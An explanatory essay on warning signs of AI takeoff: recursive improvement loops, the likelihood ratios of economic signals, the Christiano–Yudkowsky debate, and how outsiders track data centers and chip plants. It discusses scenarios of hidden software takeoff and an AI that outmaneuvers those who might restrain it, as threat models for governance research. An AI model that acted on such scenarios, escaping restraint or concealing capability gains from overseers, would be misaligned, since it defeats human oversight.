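# Physical buildout and hidden software progress as warning signs of AI takeoff

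## How AI progress could feed on itself, and who would see it

Takeoff is the period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

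Good had no such machine to study. Today the leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own research and development (R&D). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say they think AI systems are on track to do most of that work within a few years. The group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Whether anyone outside the companies would notice progress speeding up depends a good deal on whether it comes from new chip plants, data centers and power stations, or from better software on machines that are already running.

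### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the Oxford research institute Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split Good's single loop into three. They admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary, since each loop divides further, but the split is useful for judging visibility because each loop runs through different firms and buildings.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and the techniques that get more out of a model after its main training. An AI company uses these improvements to build a better system, which then does the same research and produces further improvements. The central case is a leading AI company in which AI does all the research and engineering.

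The workforce in such a loop could be enormous even on today's chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as present ones.

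In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design work at other companies, such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of plants then produces better chips. The added computing power improves AI even without better software, because a developer can train more capable models and run more copies of them at once. Running more copies of an automated researcher amounts to hiring more staff, and those additional researchers then work on designing chips.

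The chip production loop raises the number of chips rather than their quality. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and operate the plants. More plants make more chips, more chips train better AI, and better AI designs better robots. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an 80,000 Hours explainer for general readers, adds revenue to the loop. A chip that can do a knowledge worker's job earns far more than it costs to run, and the revenue pays for more chips. This part of the loop needs no robots, and the explainer suggests it may already be under way, because leading AI companies' computing power was growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

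### Delays, and which loop comes first

Each feedback loop involves a delay. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, though improvements made after the main training take much less. For chip technology, the delay is many months. Plants can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the first batch of better chips adds little to the much larger existing stock. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every twelve months, and if the number of chips follows revenue, it takes about a year to print as many as already exist. A developer could benefit sooner by giving its largest training runs a bigger share of the new chips. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer still to have an effect, because the machines have to be built and installed before they can print chips. Building a new chip plant takes years.

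All these delays might shrink as AI improves, so the figures describe the beginning of a takeoff better than its later stages. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as a passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely because of the delays. A shortage of computing power and the length of training runs would both slow a takeoff, and a model of takeoff speeds gives one that lasts months even under very aggressive assumptions.

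The paper predicts that AI will take over the three kinds of work in order of their delays, shortest first. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the necessary training data from their own workflows. They also have the most reason to start there, because results come soonest. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI. Its tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robotics, where progress has been comparatively slow.

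### Three kinds of explosion

When a later loop starts, an earlier one keeps running or starts again, because new chips leave room for new software to exploit them. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many loops each needs. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, and a full-stack explosion needs all three.

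They describe the later kinds as less sudden. If an explosion requires the chip technology loop, then the software loop was too weak to produce one alone, and progress has to wait for chips. This is a comparison between different scenarios; within any one scenario, adding a loop can only speed things up.

Automation always gives an initial boost, but progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before. If output less than doubles, the boost fades.

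| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months, to train a model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to print a stock of new chips | About 75% | About 18 factors of ten |
| Full-stack | All of the above, plus building and running chip plants | Years, to build a plant | About 90% | About 23 factors of ten |

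Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software. If a company halves the computation a task needs, its effective compute doubles, as if it had twice as many chips. A thousandfold increase is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The authors call their numbers very rough, and the percentages don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower.

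The case for the hardware loops rests on a longer record than the case for the software loop. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. That is about four doublings of input for twenty of output, which matches the one-to-five ratio that Davidson and colleagues take from historical data. They expect each doubling of input to yield fewer doublings of output in future, because AI would at first multiply only the thinking part of the input and because chips are approaching physical limits. The reasoning for chip production is simpler, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. The even odds for software rest on estimates from past efficiency gains, which have wide error bars.

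How the kinds combine matters more for an observer than any one of the percentages. Davidson and colleagues sketch three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before it becomes extremely fast.
- In the bumpy one, software races ahead by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later from a slow start.
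- In the rapid one, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays so much that no lull follows.

A person watching chip plants would have years of evidence in the first scenario. In the third, the plants would come after the most abrupt change. (Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed for an explosion, so they apply the word even to the gradual scenario, whose early years would not qualify under the definition that Chan and colleagues use.)

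80,000 Hours describes a similar split in opinion within the field. One camp, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects algorithms to drive an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### Improvement without a single center

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI progress could feed on itself and become explosive without one very capable system rewriting itself in one laboratory. He described AI research as a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, so specialized AI services could take them over one after another, each speeding up work on the others.

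When Drexler wrote, state-of-the-art AI research was spread across many corporate and academic groups, and he thought it could stay that way as research was automated. Many people in many organizations would then see the acceleration. But he also thought research could become concentrated. If progress steepens and the best tools are proprietary, the leader could pull far ahead of everyone else. Because his account allows for both outcomes, it does not settle how visible a takeoff would be. Drexler does treat the automation of AI research itself as a leading indicator of acceleration, which suggests watching for it.

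### Four outsiders

An outsider here means anyone without access to a company's internal systems. How many outsiders could see a takeoff depends partly on how many parties it requires. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, builders, power companies and chip suppliers in many countries. An AI-technology explosion would still depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The owner of enough chips and the best algorithms might need nobody else for a software explosion, which Davidson and colleagues think would most likely happen in the United States. Outsiders also differ in what they can see and what they can force a company to reveal.

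The public sees building sites, planning applications, finished products and whatever a company chooses to publish, but it cannot directly compel disclosure. Some AI companies publish measures of how far they have automated their research, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven.

Investors can read the accounts of a listed company and its suppliers, and large shareholders can press management for more information. They mostly learn about spending and revenue, and a bill for chips looks the same whether the chips are used to serve customers or to run automated researchers.

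The company's home government is the only outsider that can give itself a legal right to enter, and it has so far made limited use of that power. Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules, including California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators it must report. They propose measures including standardized reports, independent evaluation of systems before internal deployment (a company's use of its own AI in its own work), and auditors stationed inside companies, modeled on American nuclear regulation and banking supervision.

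A rival state has satellites, trade data and spies, but it has no legal power over the company and could gain a right to inspect only through an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of another country's decisive lead could tempt a state to threaten or take preemptive action, so a rival's beliefs matter even when they are wrong.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the loops and the outsiders give an argument about early warning. It has five premises, and the fifth is also its conclusion.

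1. A takeoff driven by hardware needs large construction: chip plants, data centers and the power supply to run them.
2. Outsiders can see that construction, and they can read its meaning, which includes telling a takeoff from an ordinary investment boom.
3. A software loop needs little new construction, because it improves what a company can do with the chips it has.
4. A company could keep such a loop unseen.
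5. Policies keyed to construction would therefore miss a software-driven takeoff or act on it late.

Chan and colleagues come close to stating the first and third premises. They write that hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. On the fourth premise, they write that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility." 80,000 Hours illustrates the same idea by describing ten million digital researchers at work in a data center while daily life outside goes on much as before.

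The premises can fail separately. The first could hold without the second if everyone can see the construction but can't tell from it whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. The third could hold without the fourth if a software loop needs no new buildings but people still learn of it through employees, customers or a sudden run of better products. The fifth covers two ways a policy triggered by construction could fail. It would miss the takeoff if software progress never leads to a building boom, and it would take effect late if the boom comes only after the software has made its largest jump.

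## What makes an observation a warning sign

To be a warning sign of takeoff, an observation must be available to outsiders, distinguish a takeoff from an ordinary boom, and come early enough to act on. People who call a takeoff "visible" may mean any of these, and an observation can meet one requirement without meeting the others. Anyone can see a new data center, but a company might build the same one to serve more customers. A company's internal records of how much research its AI does would help tell a takeoff from a boom, but outsiders don't have them. If a company announced a system far more capable than any human expert, nobody would mistake that for an investment boom, but the time to prepare might already have passed.

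### Telling a takeoff from a boom

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change the odds that takeoff is beginning. It is the probability of the observation if takeoff is beginning, divided by its probability if takeoff is not beginning. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that takeoff is beginning. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 would then be in takeoff. Spending on chips and data centers surges in 90% of the takeoff worlds, but also in 80% of the others, because people invest heavily in ordinary booms too. That makes 90 takeoff worlds with a surge and 720 other worlds with one, so the chance of takeoff given a surge is 90 out of 810, or about 11%. The outsider learns almost nothing from the surge, however large the sums, because it is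 only 1.125 times as likely in a takeoff world as in any other.

Suppose a company's products start to improve much faster than its stock of chips grows, and that this happens in 60% of takeoff worlds and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 of them with a takeoff, it would appear in 60 takeoff worlds and 45 others, so seeing it raises the chance of takeoff from 10% to about 57%. It is less common in a takeoff than the spending surge, but far more informative because it rarely happens without one.

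If a company can hide a takeoff, the absence of a product jump is little reassurance, and a jump that does appear is weaker evidence of takeoff. The company could hold back its best systems, so suppose that a hidden takeoff produces the jump in only 20% of cases, instead of the 60% assumed before. Then 80 of the 100 takeoff worlds show no jump, and neither do 855 of the 900 others. An outsider who sees no jump should lower the chance of takeoff from 10% to only about 8.6%, compared with about 4.5% under the earlier assumption. An outsider who sees a jump should raise the chance to about 31%, instead of 57%.

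Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence. If three independent observations each have a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27, enough to raise a 10% chance to 75%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach to governments, comparing several imperfect signals rather than relying on a single definitive metric. Language models largely drafted the report, written for the research organization RAND, under the researchers' direction. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent. Orders at a chipmaker, permits for data centers and contracts with power companies can all rise because of the same boom, so counting them as three pieces of evidence would badly overstate the case.

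Choosing the percentages is the hard part, because there is no record of past AI takeoffs to count. They have to come from a theory of how a takeoff would unfold, so people with different theories can draw different conclusions from the same observation. The long argument over economic growth is the best-developed example.

### Economic growth as a test case

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable definition of slow takeoff. World output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. It would likewise double over eight years before it doubled over two. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and at 3% a year, a doubling takes more than two decades. So Christiano's slow takeoff would still be an extraordinary event. (The terms are confusing here. AI Impacts, a research group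 that took up Christiano's definition, notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.)

Growth on this scale would easily pass two of the three tests, because statistical offices publish growth figures and hardly anything except AI could cause it. People disagree about whether the growth would come early enough to serve as a warning.

Christiano thought that strange things would be happening everywhere, and people would know it, before the decisive AI systems arrived. He reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will have built a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That earlier AI would already transform the world, with growth and military capabilities almost as great as those of the more powerful one.

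A rise in world output can be a warning sign of a stronger AI only if a weaker AI is nearly as useful and spreads through the economy quickly enough to affect output noticeably. The human species looks like a counterexample to the first condition, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will optimize for it all along.

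Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve itself abruptly, went through the essay almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. In his view, chimpanzees fall short of humans because they lack general intelligence, which evolved through a fairly small change to the brain. AI developers might find something similar before shallower systems have spread through the economy.

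He also doubted that useful technology enters the economy that quickly. He wrote that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Likewise, an AI that can drive a car cannot put self-driving cars on the road by itself.

One of Yudkowsky's examples closely resembles the software loop. An AI system at DeepMind tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The next version works on itself and gets substantially better at it. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power while they debate whether to tell anyone outside the company, and they decide not to. None of this would appear in economic statistics until very late. Yudkowsky said that this was only one possible path, and that he meant it to show a gap in Christiano's reasoning. It does show a gap, because technology can improve smoothly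 without having smooth effects on the economy. But an invented story can't establish how likely such a path is.

### When growth comes too late

Another objection doesn't depend on an abrupt jump in AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what a warning is for. He proposed measuring time against the point of no return, which he defined as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk, though he added that it would probably be an extended period. Lead time then ends at that point, and a sign is early if people can read it well beforehand, however advanced AI is by then.

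Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, he argued, but possibly of different capabilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why. Kokotajlo went through a number of ways in which growth could come second:

- The first very capable systems might be extremely expensive to run. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people, while one system costing a million dollars a day could be enough to steer a political faction.
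- Speeding up the world economy may take years, because companies must design products, test them and build factories. A political or military takeover could be quicker.
- In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. Output could accelerate but doesn't, because governments are hoarding the technology.
- AI research tools might improve so fast that, by the time one generation has raised growth above 3% a year, researchers have already built several better ones, including one that is dangerous.

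The last two matter most for a hidden software loop. In both, much of AI's value goes into something other than products, either by policy or because the next version arrives before the current one has spread. Growth figures would then be a poor guide to the underlying progress, even if it were quite gradual.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent, suggesting that for much of the world the point of no return came long before economic growth took off. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world output did not really pick up until around 1850.

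A commenter on the post disputed the data, arguing that growth was already speeding up before 1700. By the commenter's figures, world population grew by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and about 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. In Britain the rate rose from 0.14% to 0.39%. Kokotajlo replied that an observer could first have seen this clearly in 1700, and that the decisive events were over by then. But he also wrote that the exchange had made him think the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had believed, which seems right. The case shows that power can shift before growth becomes obvious, but the gap may be much shorter than the 150 years his original comparison implied.

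He didn't think the arguments were conclusive, and he accepted that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. In one future he described, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, but everyone has been alarmed for years because weaker AI products are hugely profitable and research is obviously accelerating. In another, a government and a leading technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, and it soon outmaneuvers everyone who might have restrained it. Because the AI is so expensive, the economy then accelerates gradually, with a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling, as Christiano's definition requires. Someone watching only output would miss the warnings in the first future and be wrongly reassured by the gradual growth in the second.

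The share prices of AI companies might be a better warning sign than world output. When another commenter suggested them, Kokotajlo agreed that they were significantly better, though still not great. Share prices can move on expectations, before companies build factories or find customers. But those expectations can be mistaken, which makes it harder to tell a takeoff from a boom.

### A slow takeoff that looks fast

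A later post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, pointed out that gradual progress in AI could still produce a sudden change in total economic output. AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, so even if it grows at a steady rate, total output barely changes until AI has become a large part of it.

A reply evidently written by Christiano put this into a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Tripling is therefore the dividing line. If AI output grows faster than that, the one-year doubling comes before a four-year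 doubling is complete, and the takeoff counts as fast on Christiano's definition.

Here is the model with human output held at 100, for AI output that triples each year and for AI output that grows tenfold.

| Year, counted from when AI output equals human output | Total output, AI tripling | Growth in the year | Total output, AI growing tenfold | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | 103.7 | 2% | 100.1 | 0.1% |
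| 2 years before | 111.1 | 7% | 101 | 1% |
| 1 year before | 133.3 | 20% | 110 | 9% |
| Equal | 200 | 50% | 200 | 82% |
| 1 year after | 400 | 100% | 1,100 | 450% |

An observer who waits for AI to add 5 percentage points to annual growth gets the signal two years before AI matches human output in the tripling case, and one year before in the tenfold case. Collecting the statistics and agreeing on what they mean would take up some of that time. The lead time in Kokotajlo's sense could be shorter still, because the point of no return could come before AI matches human output.

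80,000 Hours reported that revenue at leading AI companies was growing four- to fivefold a year, which is above the dividing line. I would give this little weight, because revenue is not the same as output and few things keep growing at that pace. The reply gave reasons to expect something slower. People and AI may produce more together than they would separately, so AI could raise output well before it can replace anyone. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore, and called it a major crux.

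The reply's author also raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, from 30% when he wrote the original essay. Most of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, and he thought much more abrupt scenarios had become less likely, at under 10%. He expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how they value AI research relative to other work. This complicates using growth as a trigger, because AI research would be the first activity to change in a software takeoff, and ordinary statistics might put a low value on it or miss it.

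Faster growth would be strong evidence of takeoff, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. On Christiano's account, the absence has some weight, because he expects AI to be sold widely before the decisive period. It has almost none on Yudkowsky's, because he expects normal growth right up to the end.

### Would anyone act on the sign?

People may do nothing about a sign even when it is visible, informative and early. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They asked eight groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the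 time. Everyone was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

In his account, a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Each person knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know, so they can leave without looking foolish. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire, with a higher likelihood ratio, but the alarm gets more people out of the building.

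Yudkowsky claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person) will have no such alarm. He wrote that important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists in the field. People who plan to start work once AGI is clearly close are therefore waiting for a moment that won't come. He thought a serious version of that plan would specify what to do and how long before AGI arrives to start, and he saw no sign of such a schedule.

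One reader used dice to show how a breakthrough could come as a surprise. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 expects to need 20 rolls, and still expects to need 20 more just before the roll that ends the game. If the last breakthrough is like that, nothing in the preceding months looks different. But AI progress need not be like rolling dice, and treating the two as the same is a large assumption. Warning signs are also useless if they appear too often. When the essay circulated on the discussion site MetaFilter in 2017, another reader objected that AI had the opposite history, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

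Past proposals for milestones give Yudkowsky some support. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as milestones that many people once thought would show that AGI was imminent. AI systems reached them, but most people did not draw that conclusion. People had never broadly agreed beforehand that any one of them would be a sign.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and disagreed with the part about alarms. Literal fire alarms don't reliably work in the way he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment an alarm was ringing as well, and people surrounded by actors still stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She also described a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 that killed ten people, all in the restaurant,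 where customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. (She was unsure how good the evidence for that explanation was.)

Grace argued that if people often ignore alarms and yet usually escape from danger, something else must be getting them out. She thinks it is a messy process in which evidence accumulates, discussion escalates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. The belief that the world is round, for example, became respectable without needing a single event to make it so. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it, and she would like people to correct for that fear.

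Yudkowsky, as Grace read him, expects the situation to look much the same until AGI arrives, while Grace expects the evidence to keep changing, so that people can choose when to act. Her account seems to me the better description of how societies respond to risks in general. But it depends on a steady supply of public evidence and enough time for people to argue about it, and a fast software takeoff inside one company could leave them short of both. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would act in time even if the evidence were public. In the 2021 exchange, he pointed out that everyone could see Covid, yet governments still responded at their usual pace.

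One practical answer is to agree on the alarm in advance. A reader of the 2017 essay noted that childhood drills are part of why people respond to fire alarms, and suggested training people to respond to some chosen advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one. Another suggested that anyone who proposes an alarm should also say how much warning it would give. Sarma and colleagues propose such triggers for governments. Planners would revise any assumption that AGI is far off once AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

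Outsiders could test the software trigger on any model a company has released, but not on one it keeps for internal deployment. The research trigger bears much more directly on takeoff, and Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research by AI the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It is also harder to observe. The companies are best placed to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that inferring it from indirect signals outside the companies would be "far less reliable".

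## What outsiders can see of chip plants, data centers and power supply

A large data center becomes visible in stages, most of them before it runs any AI. The owner tells investors what it will spend, orders chips, and applies for permits and a grid connection. Then builders clear the land, cooling units and substations appear in satellite images, and finally the site starts to use electricity. Following these stages helps test the argument's first two premises, that a hardware-driven takeoff needs large construction and that outsiders can see this construction and interpret it.

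### From spending plans to electricity use

Listed companies give investors forecasts of their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies' combined forecast for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. The top of that range fell to $740 billion in October, after Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A cut in planned spending therefore does not necessarily mean that a company wants less computing power.

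Outsiders learn about chip orders mainly from the sellers. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who has bought which chips, and publishes the results as *AI Chip Owners*. It assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. Sales through 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip), so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation at the end of that year.

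American local authorities typically require permits for construction, water use and air quality, and these show where a data center is planned. The air permit is often the most useful to outsiders, because data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and the application lists their number and size. Some applications include blueprints. Backup capacity often matches the site's full load, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to fall well short.

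Grid applications give a more direct figure. In May 2025 the public utility in Memphis announced that the AI company xAI was receiving 150 megawatts for its Colossus data center and would get another 150 it had requested through a new substation. A company that generates its own power can avoid waiting for the grid, but its turbines are visible from the air. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that aerial photographs of Colossus showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the permits on offer covered 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

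Satellite images can also be used to check a company's claims. Khazna, which is building a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

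Images become less useful once a building is finished. Analysts can tell from them that a site is running, but not how heavily the chips are being used. For *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data center in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's analysts relied on parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers, and blurred colors over the cooling fans, which indicate motion. Epoch AI expects average consumption of 60–80% of capacity across the sites it tracks. The utility has the actual power readings, but even those would not identify the customer's business. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large, steady loads.

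### Estimating the capacity of one site

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a guide to how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this connection.

Analysts first identify the type of cooling in a high-resolution image, count the units and measure or count their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the cooling capacity of each unit. The rest is arithmetic:

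IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers can draw. The overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates the whole facility's peak demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

Estimating chips from power takes more guesswork. Analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. They divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, and convert the result into H100-equivalents. If a company has disclosed its chips, analysts can instead calculate power from the chips and use the result to check the cooling estimate.

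Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is one of the best-documented sites. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put it at 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The estimate grew as follows.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins | None |
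| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars neatly parked beside it; trucks and equipment remain at Building 2 | 103 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | Completion date for Building 2 in a state filing, which later images support | 206 MW |
| March 24, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but with fewer cars | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | A month has passed since Oracle gave 200 MW as operational; Epoch AI assumes that Buildings 3 and 4 have started | 412 MW |
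| September 10, 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six of the eight buildings | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | No confirmation; Epoch AI extrapolates from the pace of Building 3 | 824 MW |

Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of a single building, including cooling and other overhead. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. For eight buildings, the range is about 1,110 to 1,520 megawatts, and the preferred figure is 1,180. Across all its sites, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. At Abilene that would mean about 590 to 1,150 megawatts, but Oracle's figure for the first six buildings rules out the bottom of the range. Timing is a larger source of uncertainty, because the working capacity was still 618 megawatts if the last two buildings had not started by November 1.

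The method has failed more badly elsewhere. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

A good estimate of a data center's power can still come with a poor estimate of its computing capacity. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because analysts had changed their minds about which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

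### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reported that the sites catalogued by Epoch AI held about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, which totaled 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and that Epoch's ownership data linked 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

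The catalog has since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives coverage of 44% of global AI computing in September 2026, across 86 sites. By December 3 the estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An interval that wide means that outsiders know the capacity of some large sites better than they know how much they have missed. Much of the remainder is probably obscure rather than secret, because many sites below 100 megawatts attract no press coverage. (Finding a site that somebody has deliberately hidden is a harder problem, and it matters mainly for international agreements.)

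Outsiders can know that a region has a gigawatt of new capacity without knowing which AI developer is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from other companies, and they often keep the details secret. In one October revision, Epoch AI listed Meta as both the chip owner and the user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, but marked both entries "speculative".

### Chip plants

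Chip plants are easier to follow because they depend on few suppliers. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Large data centers are more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers draw more than 10 megawatts.

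A new plant also has to appear in its suppliers' order books before it can produce anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a covert plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to stay true for some years. If AI and robots began to multiply chip production, ASML's deliveries, memory output and packaging capacity would all have to rise, so outsiders would have several independent signs to check.

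A shortage of one component can limit a country's output of AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many Huawei can make. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chips become harder to follow after they leave the factory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate for legal imports is fairly tight, at 395,000 to 570,000, because the sellers publish accounts. The range is 193,500 to 1,345,000 for smuggled chips and 600,000 to 1.8 million for the largest item, computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. News of one smuggling case raised the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A second, independent ChinaTalk estimate,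 based on the computing needs of Chinese AI models, came to nearly the same total, but that does little to show where the chips are.

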